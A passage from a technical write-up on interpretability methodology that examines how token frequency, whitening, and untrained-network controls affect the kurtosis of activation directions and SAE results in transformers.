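which equals $V$ when all tokens are equally common. Under Zipf's law with 50,000 tokens, it is only about 80. The variance of the background therefore differs between directions by about $\sqrt{2/80}$, or 16%. Directions near the peak will typically have an excess kurtosis between about 160 and 225 instead of exactly 190.

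Token frequency affects even random directions, whose excess kurtosis scatters around zero with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{24/80}$, or 0.55. This is the formula for the sampling error of a Gaussian's excess kurtosis, with the effective number of tokens in place of the number of positions. Collecting more text does not reduce the scatter, because new positions mostly repeat the same vectors. The theorem that most projections look Gaussian requires nearly orthogonal data points, but in a lookup model about one pair of positions in 80 has identical vectors.

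### What whitening does

Whitening raises the kurtosis of single-token directions further. To see why, let $L$ be the squared height of a token's spike divided by the variance of all the other tokens along the same direction. The formula becomes

$$\kappa \approx \frac{3 + pL^2}{(1 + pL)^2} - 3.$$

For raw random embeddings, $L$ is about $d$. As $L$ grows, the other tokens contribute less and less to the projection, and the kurtosis approaches $1/p$, the value for a perfect detector of a rare token.

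Along a typical token's direction, much of the background variance comes from the most common tokens, which each overlap with that direction only slightly but occur very often. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, which shrinks the directions of common tokens the most. The direction that picks out a token in whitened space therefore overlaps less with theirs, and $L$ increases.

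The size of the increase follows from a constraint. After whitening, every direction has unit variance, and a token supplies a share $s = pL/(1+pL)$ of the variance along its own direction. These shares add up to $d$ over the vocabulary, since the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations, averages $d$ over positions. For random embeddings, $L$ is nearly the same for all tokens, so it must satisfy

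$$\sum_t \frac{p_t L}{1 + p_t L} = d.$$

With 768 dimensions and 50,000 Zipf-distributed tokens, the solution is $L \approx 1{,}470$, almost twice the raw value. The peak excess kurtosis rises from 190 to about 365 and moves from rank 67 to about rank 129.

| Token rank | Share of positions | Perfect detector | Own random embedding | Same, after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88% | 109 | 84 | 95 |
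| 67 | 0.13% | 759 | 190 | 328 |
| 100 | 0.088% | 1,135 | 183 | 359 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 11,400 | 45 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 114,000 | 5 | 18 |

If the text contains fewer distinct tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening can isolate each token along its own direction, and each of these directions reaches the perfect-detector value. This can happen with a small sample, a narrow type of text or a small vocabulary. ICA operates on whitened data, so it is well suited to finding these single-token spikes.

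### How far real frequencies depart from Zipf's law

The formulas above depend on $p$ and hold for any set of frequencies. Zipf's law only determines which rank has which frequency and how many tokens effectively contribute to the background.

Language models usually split text with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that token frequencies come closer to Zipf's law as the number of merges grows. The law fits worst for the most common words, which are often more frequent than it predicts, and for rare words, whose frequencies depend heavily on the sample and its subject matter. Berman and Stapleton also used the frequency of a single token to predict the entropy of the token distribution in a collection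 of newsgroup posts. For tokens away from the extreme ranks, the prediction was within about 10% of the measured value, and it was most stable for tokens between ranks 100 and 2,000.

That range includes the whitened peak at rank 129 and nearly reaches the unwhitened peak at rank 67. But entropy is an average over all tokens, so a good match is only weak evidence of how often any particular rare token occurs.

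*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) plots token frequencies in one million tokens of the Pile, the corpus that Liu and Han used. The distribution is Zipfian with a long, sparse tail. Even under an exact Zipf's law, a token of rank 10,000 would occur only about nine times in such a sample, and the rarest of 50,000 tokens fewer than twice. A single sample may therefore differ widely from the expected values in the bottom rows of the table.

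Departures from the ideal Zipf law change the effective number of tokens most when they affect the most frequent tokens. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) gives the frequency of "the" in very large English corpora as 5.9%, while the ideal law assigns 8.8% to the top token of 50,000. Mandelbrot's version of the law can lower the top frequencies by adding a constant to the rank. With a constant of 2.7, the effective number of tokens rises from about 80 to about 300. The unwhitened peak stays at 190 and moves only from rank 67 to rank 77, while the whitened peak falls from 365 to about 310. Errors in the frequency law thus have a modest effect on the size of the peak. An analyst should still count the tokens in the sample and use those frequencies directly.

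### Counting occurrences or vocabulary entries

Kurtosis also depends on whether the calculation counts each occurrence of a word (a "token") or each distinct word (a "type") once. In activations collected from running text, common words contribute many rows. A static embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary entry, so a calculation on its rows gives equal weight to "the" and "isotropy", although "the" is more than a million times as frequent, according to Yokoi and colleagues.

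Their method, Zipfian whitening, restores word frequencies to the analysis of static embeddings. It subtracts the frequency-weighted mean of the word vectors, multiplies each centred vector by $\sqrt{p_t}$, and computes a singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. It then uses the singular values and directions to whiten the unscaled centred vectors. It differs from ordinary whitening only in weighting every average by word frequency. Yokoi and colleagues point out that ordinary whitening of activations from running text already has this weighting, because each word appears in the data in proportion to its frequency.

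The choice of weights affects how useful the vectors are. On a benchmark that compares sentence vectors with human similarity ratings, whitening raised the score of GloVe word vectors from 46.2 to 52.2 with equal weights and to 66.9 with frequency weights. For the language model BERT, frequency-weighted whitening raised the score from 63.8 to 64.9, while an approximation of equal weighting lowered it to 60.5. Equal weighting is therefore useful as a control but does not describe the embeddings better. These experiments concern means and covariances, so the effect on kurtosis has to be worked out separately.

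Under equal weighting, every vocabulary entry has $p = 1/V$, so the perfect detectors of all 50,000 tokens have the same excess kurtosis, about 49,995. The own-embedding directions of a random table also have equal excess kurtosis, about 11 for 768 dimensions. This is close to $d^2/V$, the excess kurtosis of a direction that points at one of $V$ noise vectors. The peak of 190 disappears, which confirms that it came from the uneven frequencies. The remaining excess kurtosis comes from choosing a direction to fit one of 50,000 points.

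Published ICA analyses of static embeddings use different weightings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used both kinds:

- For 300-dimensional word vectors trained on a 17-million-word corpus, they drew 100,000 words with replacement in proportion to frequency, which produced 14,942 distinct words. They then added one copy each of the 15,058 most frequent words not yet drawn.
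- For fastText vectors in seven languages, they used 50,000 words per language, each counted once.

In the first dataset, the added words make up 13% of the rows, so the result lies between the two weightings. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the weighting by testing how well the ICA components performed on word analogies and word similarity. Sampling in proportion to $p$ or $p^{3/4}$ worked best, and they took the simpler option. That is a sensible way to choose useful components, but the kurtosis values from the two datasets are not comparable.

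The directions ICA finds may depend less on how words are weighted than their kurtosis does. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched ICA components of fastText vectors, with each word counted once, to those of BERT activations at 100,000 positions in running text. Many of the components corresponded, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, and numbers. Since fastText vectors do not depend on context, the match suggests that much of what ICA finds in a contextual model can be recovered from word identity. Yamagiwa and colleagues also report no pronounced frequency bias in the ICA components, whereas some of the leading principal components track word frequency. They base this on coloured scatter plots of four pairs of components, which show where common and rare words lie along each component. Frequency could still affect the size of the kurtosis.

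Liu and Han also ran ICA on the embedding matrices of their three models. That analysis has one row per vocabulary entry (50,257 in GPT-2 Small, 256,000 in Gemma 2 2B and 248,320 in Qwen 3.5 2B Base), whereas their residual stream analysis has one row per sampled token position. The embedding-layer kurtosis therefore can't be used as a baseline for later layers unless each embedding is first weighted by how often its token occurs in the sample.

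### The embeddings-only control

The control repeats the analysis on a lookup model that receives exactly the same text.

1. Record the token at every position in the original analysis, so that both analyses use the same documents and the same token counts.
2. Replace each activation with that token's row in the model's trained embedding matrix. Leave out any position vectors.
3. Apply the same preprocessing and the same search, and keep the kurtosis of every direction it returns.
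4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a table of random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension. Use several tables to see how much the result varies.
5. Flatten the frequencies and repeat steps 2 to 4. For a lookup model, this means running the search on one row per distinct token.
6. Flatten the frequencies for the original activations too. If token $t$ occurs $n_t$ times and the sample has $K$ distinct tokens, give each of its positions the weight $1/(K n_t)$. Use these weights for the mean, the covariance, the search objective and the kurtosis.

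The random table shows how much kurtosis the token counts and the search produce without any learning. The trained table adds what the model has learned about individual tokens. Any difference between the trained table and the original activations comes from the layers in between, which add context and can also transform the current token's representation.

The trained embedding table can contain a lot of interpretable structure. Liu and Han found that the Qwen embedding of "queen" scores highly on components they labelled as royalty, women and the letter Q. Because this structure is learned, an embeddings-only control must use the random table to be a baseline for learning, while one that uses the trained table is a baseline for contextual computation.

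The original activations may well have lower kurtosis than either table, because context adds variation along a single-token direction and so makes the spike smaller relative to the total variation. Interference from other features has the same effect. A layer whose highest kurtosis is below the baseline can still contain learned contextual features, but its kurtosis is not evidence of them.

Yokoi and colleagues approximated equal weighting of words for BERT by scaling each vector by the reciprocal of its word's frequency. This can produce the right mean, but kurtosis would raise the scaling factor to the fourth power. For kurtosis, each position has to be weighted by the reciprocal frequency instead, with its vector left unchanged.

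Flattening also makes the estimate noisy, because a token that occurs once then has as much influence as one that occurs 50,000 times. Dropping every token with fewer than 20 occurrences would reduce this noise, but it would raise the baseline by more than a factor of ten. In a million Zipf-distributed positions, about 4,400 distinct tokens would remain, and in 768 dimensions a whitened random table of that size has directions with an excess kurtosis of about 130. Unless the random table goes through the same filter, the comparison will make the trained model look more unusual than it is.

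Flattening also does not remove single-token detectors. A direction that isolates one common word almost perfectly can have higher kurtosis after flattening, because the word then counts as rare. The flattened value measures how well a direction separates a token from the rest of the vocabulary, while the occurrence-weighted value also depends on how often the token appears. A separate test is needed to determine whether a particular direction responds to more than the current token.

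### Signs of the effect in trained models

The "after" component from Liu and Han's audit comes from the first residual stream layer of GPT-2 Small and has an excess kurtosis of 298. The current token is enough to reproduce its activation. On two test sentences containing "after", the component's scores were −22.4 and −22.7. Replacing the word with "when" or "through" changed the scores to −1.0 and 1.5.

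These numbers allow a rough comparison with a random table. ICA scores have unit variance over the fitting sample, so a spike about 22.6 standard deviations high that occurs at a fraction $p$ of positions contributes $p \times 22.6^4$ to the kurtosis. To contribute about 300, the spike must occur at roughly 0.12% of positions. At this frequency, a whitened random table with 768 dimensions would have an excess kurtosis of about 340, so the component's kurtosis is no higher than an untrained model would produce. This estimate relies on two test sentences and assumes that the background tokens follow a Zipf distribution. Counting "after" in the sample would check it directly.

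Other results from Liu and Han are consistent with this. Annotators classified 54 of the 150 audited components as tied mainly to the identity of a word, the largest category. In all three models, the higher a component's kurtosis, the less context it tended to take to reproduce its activation, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Single-token spikes would produce this pattern, but so would learned features that respond to short phrases.

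*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports kurtosis along individual coordinates for every layer of ESM2-650M, a protein language model that reads amino acids as tokens. Excess kurtosis is above 3 only in layers 0 and 1. The paper suggests that this is "likely" because the embedding layer's output is a token lookup. Across the layers it studied, kurtosis along the coordinates has a correlation of 0.97 with kurtosis along random directions, so the heavy tails are probably not confined to a few special coordinates.

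Layer 0 is the embedding layer, so its heavy tails come from the embedding table and the token counts. Token frequency alone is unlikely to explain them. Proteins consist mainly of 20 amino acids, and a random table of 20 equally common vectors has an average excess kurtosis of about −0.3 along a random direction. For the excess kurtosis to exceed 3, some tokens must have values far from the others. A coordinate that separates one amino acid from all the rest exceeds 3 if that amino acid fills fewer than about one position in eight. Training may have produced such embeddings, or rare symbols may have unusually large vectors.

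ESM3, a later protein model, has the opposite profile. Its early layers are close to Gaussian, and its kurtosis peaks at about 1.4 in the middle layers. It also converts tokens into vectors before its first layer, so a lookup stage does not always produce high kurtosis along typical directions. To see how much of the difference between the two models comes from the learned vectors, one could compute each model's kurtosis from its embedding table and token counts, then repeat the calculation with random tables.

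## Building an untrained network to compare against

A token lookup baseline leaves out everything a transformer does after the embedding step. Attention, nonlinear layers, normalisation and residual addition could each change the tails of the activations even without training. To measure their effect, an analyst runs the same text through a network with the same architecture but no learned computation and repeats the search for heavy-tailed directions. Several networks fit that description, and they differ in what else they share with the trained model.

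### Four control networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built four controls for the Pythia models. The step-0 model uses the weights from before training, which Pythia's developers released. Two re-randomised models replace each weight matrix with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix; one also replaces the embeddings, and the other keeps them. The last control keeps the trained network but feeds it new Gaussian noise for every token occurrence, so two occurrences of "after" enter as unrelated vectors.

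| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | Architecture, text, token counts, one fixed random vector per token | All learning, including the scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised, embeddings replaced | Architecture, text, token counts, one fixed random vector per token, mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned directions, similarities between tokens, alignment between layers |
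| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | Architecture, text, token counts, learned token vectors, mean and variance of each other matrix | Learned computation in the layers |
| Trained network, fresh noise per occurrence | All trained weights after the embedding | Token identity, token frequency, all patterns in the text |

Only the step-0 model and the re-randomised model with new embeddings are baselines for everything the trained model learned. A re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings also keeps the information learned about individual tokens, as the embeddings-only control does, so comparing against it tests only what the layers learned.

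The fresh-noise control keeps the trained weights but replaces the text input with new random noise at every position. Heap and colleagues used it to find the chance level of their auto-interpretability scores. For kurtosis, it shows what tails the trained layers produce when no input ever repeats. Standard Gaussian noise also changes the scale of the input, because its mean square is 1 per coordinate. *Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) reports a mean square of about 0.0014 for the combined token and position embeddings of a trained GPT-2 model. In such a model, the noise should have the same variance as the embeddings, or it will make up a much larger share of the residual stream than they do.

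### Why the scale of the weights matters

Heap and colleagues found that, on several SAE metrics, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 model did. They suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow through the residual stream. They did not test this explanation, but weight scale has large effects on an untrained transformer.

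Attention shows the effect of weight scale most clearly. GPT-2's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 768 coordinates and normalised inputs, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31. If scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the softmax spreads its weight over effectively a fraction $e^{-s^2}$ of the available positions, or 91% here. Doubling the query and key weights quadruples the scores and reduces the fraction to 22%. Tripling them puts more than half the weight on about ten positions in a context of a thousand tokens. A step-0 attention head therefore averages over almost the whole context, while a re-randomised head with larger weights may copy mainly from a few tokens.

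Copying preserves heavy tails much better than averaging does. The attention weights also become heavy-tailed. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a softmax over $d$ entries puts all its weight on one of them, the excess kurtosis of each entry grows in proportion to $d$. This is the on-off formula with $p = 1/d$.

Scale also determines how much of the residual stream comes directly from the embeddings. In a 12-block GPT-2 model, Zhou and Bordelon found that the summed squared outputs of the blocks grew from about 100 times the squared embedding at initialisation to about 5,700 times after 15,000 training updates. Matching the trained weight scales may reproduce some of this growth, but it cannot reproduce the part that comes from trained weights lining up with their inputs.

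Matching only the mean and variance of a matrix also loses any structure within it. Suppose one of 768 columns has entries 20 times as large as the rest. The re-randomised matrix has no such column, but its entries are on average about 23% larger than the ordinary entries of the original. Two stricter versions keep more of the trained matrix. One shuffles the entries, which preserves their exact distribution, and the other replaces the singular vectors with random ones, which preserves the singular values. If the kurtosis differs considerably between these versions, it depends on the sizes of the weights as well as on what they compute.

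### Gaussian over weights or over tokens

For a fixed input, the activations of a wide network are known to be Gaussian over random draws of the weights. In Zhou and Bordelon's version of this result, a residual stream coordinate follows a Gaussian random walk through the layers as width and depth grow together. An interpretability analysis instead fixes the weights and varies the tokens, so this result doesn't rule out heavy-tailed directions in an untrained network.

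In an untrained network without attention, "after" enters with the same vector each time it occurs, so each layer also outputs the same vector for it each time. With the weights fixed, every layer is therefore a lookup table, and a direction that isolates "after" has high kurtosis for the reasons given in the previous section. The projection of the vector for "after" onto a fixed direction would look Gaussian over many redraws of the weights, but the weights are not redrawn between tokens.

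The coordinates of a single activation vector behave more like redraws of the weights, because each coordinate of a layer's output uses its own set of random weights. For a given input, the coordinates are therefore independent and Gaussian with equal variance. This makes coordinate kurtosis close to zero in an untrained residual stream, even when the same activations have a direction kurtosis in the hundreds.

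### Linear layers move heavy tails

A linear layer multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix $W$. Projecting the result onto a direction $v$ gives

$$v \cdot (Wx) = (W^{\top} v) \cdot x.$$

The projection of the output onto $v$ equals the projection of the input onto $W^{\top}v$. Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so the length of $W^{\top}v$ makes no difference. If $W$ is invertible, every input direction corresponds to some output direction, so the highest kurtosis over all directions stays the same. If $W$ has fewer outputs than inputs, the output may lose some heavy-tailed projections but cannot gain new ones.

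Whitening removes all linear distortion up to a rotation, so ICA should find the same components before and after an invertible linear layer, apart from differences in numerical optimisation. Row normalisation breaks this equivalence because it divides each vector by a different number.

Even in an untrained network, a linear layer can change the kurtosis of typical random directions because it stretches some directions more than others.

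The argument does not apply to attention, which multiplies by matrices but also combines different token positions. Averaging $T$ independent values divides their excess kurtosis by $T$. An untrained head with nearly uniform attention therefore greatly weakens the spike from a single rare token, although the residual connection still passes that spike on directly.

Uniform attention adds an artifact of its own. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, position $i$ averages $i$ values, and the variance of the average is proportional to $1/i$. The first few positions therefore have much larger outputs than the rest. If the values are independent Gaussians and the context has 1,024 tokens, pooling all positions gives the attention output an excess kurtosis of

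$$3 \times \frac{\mathrm{mean}(1/i^2)}{(\mathrm{mean}(1/i))^2} - 3 \approx 87$$

along every direction. The effect is much weaker in the residual stream, where the embedding and other layers add variance at every position. An analyst who studies attention outputs should compare trained and untrained networks at the same positions or leave out the earliest ones.

### Mixing and residual addition

Ji and colleagues study how layers change the excess kurtosis of individual coordinates. If an output coordinate is a weighted sum of $d$ independent inputs with the same variance and excess kurtosis $\gamma_u$, and the squared weights $a_i^2$ add up to 1, the earlier formula for sums of independent parts gives $\gamma_y = \gamma_u \sum_i a_i^4$.

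With weights of equal magnitude, each $a_i^4$ is $1/d^2$ and the excess kurtosis falls by a factor of $d$. With Gaussian weights scaled to unit length, it falls by a factor of about $d/3$, or 257 for 768 coordinates.

Residual addition keeps the old coordinate and adds the output of a new layer to it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the excess kurtosis then stays on the order of its original value $\gamma_x$, because no averaging over $d$ coordinates takes place. In a wide network their exact formula simplifies to

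$$\gamma_y \approx \frac{\gamma_x}{(1 + m_2)^2},$$

where $m_2$ is the variance that the new layer adds to an old variance of 1. For a ReLU layer $m_2 = 1/2$, so the coordinate keeps 44% of its excess kurtosis. Residual addition in an untrained network therefore dilutes the tails, though far less than dense mixing does. If every block adds the same variance, 12 blocks reduce the original excess kurtosis by a factor of $(1 + 12/2)^2 = 49$. Ji and colleagues also say that residual connections can amplify non-Gaussianity, but in this formula they only reduce it. Amplification would have to come from dependence between the stream and the layer's output, which training can create.

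Both results assume that the coordinates are independent. Ji and colleagues call this a mean-field approximation, since normalisation makes the coordinates depend on each other. The assumption fails badly for a token lookup table, where the token's identity determines all 768 coordinates. Mixing then makes each coordinate look more Gaussian, but the token is still isolated along a different direction. The residual result also averages over random weights. With fixed weights, a block's output for "after" includes a part that repeats every time the word occurs, so it can add to the token's spike instead of acting as independent noise.

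### What a nonlinearity adds

Linear layers cannot create heavy-tailed projections, but nonlinear ones can. Let $r = \max(0, z)$ be the output of a ReLU for a standard Gaussian input $z$. Half of the values are zero and the rest follow the positive half of the Gaussian, which gives the moments

$$E[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \quad E[r^2] = \frac12, \quad E[r^3] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}, \quad E[r^4] = \frac32.$$

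The variance is $\frac12 - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. Expanding $(r - E[r])^4$ gives a fourth central moment of

$$\frac32 - \frac{4}{\pi} + \frac{3}{2\pi} - \frac{3}{4\pi^2} \approx 0.628.$$

The excess kurtosis is therefore $0.628/0.341^2 - 3 \approx 2.4$. For GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, Ji and colleagues calculate about 3.1. So an untrained hidden neuron can have an excess kurtosis of 2 or 3 without responding to anything in particular.

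Most of this excess kurtosis disappears when the hidden layer's output is projected back to the residual stream. With 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 residual coordinates, the variance along a direction aligned with one neuron's output vector includes about four times as much from the other neurons as from that neuron. The neuron therefore supplies a fifth of the variance. Its excess kurtosis of 2.4 is scaled by the square of that share, which leaves about $2.4/25$, or 0.1, along the direction. If the inputs are Gaussian, a single random ReLU layer cannot explain excess kurtosis in the tens or hundreds.

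Heavy tails in the inputs largely survive the same layer. Suppose the inputs are the previous section's random 768-dimensional embeddings, whose excess kurtosis peaked at 190 along the own-embedding directions. A random ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons maps these embeddings to vectors whose variance is less evenly spread over directions. The effective number of dimensions is $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance. For independent weights, it is about 430 instead of 768. The peak excess kurtosis along a token's own output vector is about a quarter of that, or roughly 105, and whitening would recover most of the drop from 190.

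A ReLU could also increase a token's kurtosis if one of its neurons were aligned with that token's embedding. It would remove about two-thirds of the background variance but leave the spike nearly unchanged, raising the peak from 190 to about 545. Random neurons are almost never aligned this closely with one token's embedding, but training can align them.

### Depth relative to width

In a network without normalisation or residual connections, the kurtosis of an activation over redraws of the weights grows with depth. Each random layer multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by a factor that averages 1 but varies slightly with the weights. After many layers, some draws of the weights produce much longer vectors than others. Over all draws, each coordinate therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavy tails.

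For ReLU layers of width $n$, with weights scaled to keep the average squared length constant, each factor has a variance of $5/n$. After $\ell$ such layers, a coordinate of the next linear layer has an excess kurtosis of

$$3\left[\left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^{\ell} - 1\right] \approx 3\left(e^{5\ell/n} - 1\right).$$

The ratio of depth to width determines the result. Twelve layers of width 768 give 0.24, while 100 layers of width 100 give about 390. For linear layers, the 5 becomes a 2, and a single layer gives $6/n$, the value Ji and colleagues derive for Gaussian weights applied to Gaussian inputs.

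Transformers largely avoid this growth because they normalise the input to each block. The squared lengths of successive block outputs then vary independently, so their sum varies less relative to its size as blocks are added. For $\ell$ ReLU blocks with $n$ hidden neurons each, ignoring attention and the embedding, the excess kurtosis over redraws of the weights is about $15/(n\ell)$, or 0.0004 for twelve blocks with 3,072 neurons each. This agrees with the Gaussian random walk in Zhou and Bordelon's analysis.

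None of these values is the kurtosis of a direction measured over tokens. The difference is clearest in a deep linear network, where kurtosis over weights grows with depth but, for any fixed invertible weights, the highest direction kurtosis over tokens stays the same at every depth. A plain ReLU network can stretch different tokens by different amounts, which makes their activation lengths unequal and raises the kurtosis of random directions. This effect is smaller than the variation between redraws of the weights, because all tokens pass through the same weights, and row normalisation removes it.

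### Measurements before and after training

Zhou and Bordelon report coordinate kurtosis in a GPT-2-style model with 12 blocks and 768 residual coordinates, which they trained with the Muon optimiser. They measured each activation vector separately, at two positions in each of eight texts. The table gives the median excess kurtosis over the 16 vectors from the first block.

| Quantity | At initialisation | After 4,500 updates |
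|---|---|---|
| Input to GELU | 0.03 | 54.8 |
| Output of GELU | 3.09 | 138.1 |
| MLP output added to the residual stream | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The values at initialisation fit the theory. GELU produces an excess kurtosis near 3, and the next weight matrix removes it. The exact value after GELU depends on the scale of the input. For this model's weights it should be about 3.2, and sampling error could easily explain the difference. The excess kurtosis of a Gaussian vector with 768 coordinates has a standard error of about 0.18, so the residual stream values are also compatible with zero.

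Training greatly increases the kurtosis of the hidden layer. The input to GELU is one normalised activation projected onto the weight vectors of 3,072 neurons, so a value of 54.8 means that a few neurons respond to this token far more strongly than the rest. The residual stream remains close to Gaussian in its own coordinates, so near-zero coordinate kurtosis can coexist with strongly non-Gaussian responses along learned directions. The first block is exceptional, since the median excess kurtosis of the input to GELU over all 12 blocks is only 0.51.

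The choice of optimiser can affect these comparisons. Zhou and Bordelon's theory predicts that residual stream coordinates stay Gaussian under Muon and ordinary gradient descent but not, in general, under Adam. This supports Elhage and colleagues' tentative explanation for the special status of coordinates.

Experiments by Ji and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter too. They trained 24-layer models and found that coordinate kurtosis rose rapidly in a residual model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. It rose more slowly with KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices. It stayed near zero in a model without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo and a special initialisation. That model's average accuracy on eight tasks was 43.5%, compared with 44.9% for the AdamW model. A model can therefore perform similarly without high coordinate kurtosis, and an increase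 over the untrained network may partly reflect the optimiser and architecture. An untrained network also cannot control for massive activations, which are absent at initialisation.

### Toy models of sparse inputs

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an untrained network might seem to contain interpretable features, and test both on small artificial examples. The text may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create or increase apparent sparsity.

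Their simplest example has three sparse features. They drew 10,000 samples of each from a Lomax distribution, which produces mostly small positive values and occasional very large ones, and used a random matrix to project them into two dimensions. Each feature formed an arm of points extending from the origin. After the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network with eight hidden neurons, the arms were still visible, and fewer points lay between them.

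The arms survive because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The network therefore maps each straight arm either to zero or to another straight arm with the same relative distances along it. The emptier space between the arms is harder to generalise from, because the evidence for it is one two-dimensional illustration.

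This example is also an extreme case for kurtosis, because Heap and colleagues used a Lomax distribution with a shape parameter of 1. That distribution has an infinite mean and undefined kurtosis, so the kurtosis estimated from a sample mainly reflects the sample size. A Lomax distribution has finite kurtosis only if its shape parameter exceeds 4.

In a larger test, Heap and colleagues used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active in each sample and some correlation between them. As a control, they drew Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both datasets through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs separately. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the true features of the sparse inputs almost perfectly.

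The true features of the random network's outputs are unknown, so their recovery can't be tested. Heap and colleagues instead measured how sparse an SAE's latents could be at a given reconstruction quality. SAEs achieved much greater sparsity for the sparse data than for the Gaussian data on the network's inputs, but the difference was small on its outputs. They suggest that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input.

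They repeated the test with GloVe word vectors, which start closer to their Gaussian control than the artificial sparse data did. For both the word vectors and the Gaussian inputs, SAEs again balanced sparsity and accuracy better on a random network's outputs than on its inputs.

This apparent sparsity need not mean heavy tails. For Gaussian inputs, the network's outputs along a single neuron's output direction would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.1, because the toy network has the same four-to-one ratio of hidden neurons to outputs as the earlier example. The sparsity could also come from an uneven spread of variance across dimensions. By the earlier calculation, a random network of this shape reduces the effective number of dimensions from 256 to about 143, and an SAE needs fewer latents to reconstruct data that occupy fewer dimensions. Training another SAE on Gaussian vectors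 with the same covariance as the network's outputs could separate the two explanations. If it achieved the same sparsity, the covariance would be enough to explain the result.

Heap and colleagues do not claim to know whether preservation or amplification matters more in real transformers. For direction kurtosis, preservation is better supported, because invertible linear layers preserve that kurtosis exactly and repeated tokens make the input heavy-tailed.

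### Running the comparison

The untrained control should differ from the original analysis only in the network's weights.

1. Choose the control that matches the claim. Use a re-randomised model with new embeddings for claims about learning in general, and keep the trained embeddings for claims about what the layers learned. Add a step-0 model to see how much depends on weight scale.
2. Run the same documents through the control and record activations at the same layers and positions. Apply the same preprocessing.
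3. Search the new activations from scratch. Directions found in the trained network have no special relation to the random weights, so reusing them would only repeat the random-direction test.
4. Repeat the process with several draws of the weights. A released step-0 checkpoint is a single draw, but the original initialisation code can produce more.
5. Compare the full range of kurtosis values as well as the highest one, and include random directions from the same layer of each network.

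At the embedding layer, a re-randomised model with new embeddings is just a random lookup table, so its results should match those of the embeddings-only control, apart from differences between random draws. Any larger discrepancy points to a mistake in the preprocessing or the choice of positions, which the analyst should correct before comparing deeper layers.

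## What sparse autoencoders find in untrained transformers

Several research groups have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They measured how well the SAEs reconstruct activations and how easily a language model can explain the latents, but not direction kurtosis. Their results are still relevant to kurtosis because they show what kinds of patterns an untrained transformer contains.

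Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with the four control networks described in the previous section. They first posted the work in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version they presented at ICLR 2026 has a title about the metrics instead, and in it they recommend treating common SAE metrics as useful but insufficient evidence.

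### Explanation scores in trained and untrained Pythia models

The experiments cover five models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, using residual stream activations on 100 million tokens of web text. Each TopK SAE kept the 32 largest latents at each token position and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual coordinate, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B.

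They scored the latents as follows:

1. Sample 100 latents at random from each SAE.
2. Show a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, the text that activates a latent most strongly, and have it write an explanation.
3. Give the same model the explanation and a set of passages in which some tokens are marked. In some passages the marks are on tokens that activate the latent, and in others they are on tokens that do not.
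4. Have the model judge which passages have correct marks.

This procedure is called fuzzing. Its score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the step-0 model and both re-randomised models. Only the control that feeds fresh noise to the trained network scored near chance. A second test, in which the model had to pick out passages containing any activating token, gave similar results.

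An appendix lists two randomly sampled latents per layer for each version of Pythia-6.9B. The table below averages their scores and a measure of token entropy, which the next subsection explains. Each value is a mean over eight latents.

| Network | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
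| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings replaced | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained, fresh noise per occurrence | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The mean scores have standard errors of up to about 0.05, so the lead of the untrained and re-randomised networks in the later layers is only suggestive. The gap between all of these networks and the noise control is far too large to be due to chance.

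Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern, and the noise control was usually the worst. One common metric, the rise in a language model's prediction loss when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, is unusable here because a network with random weights predicts badly either way.

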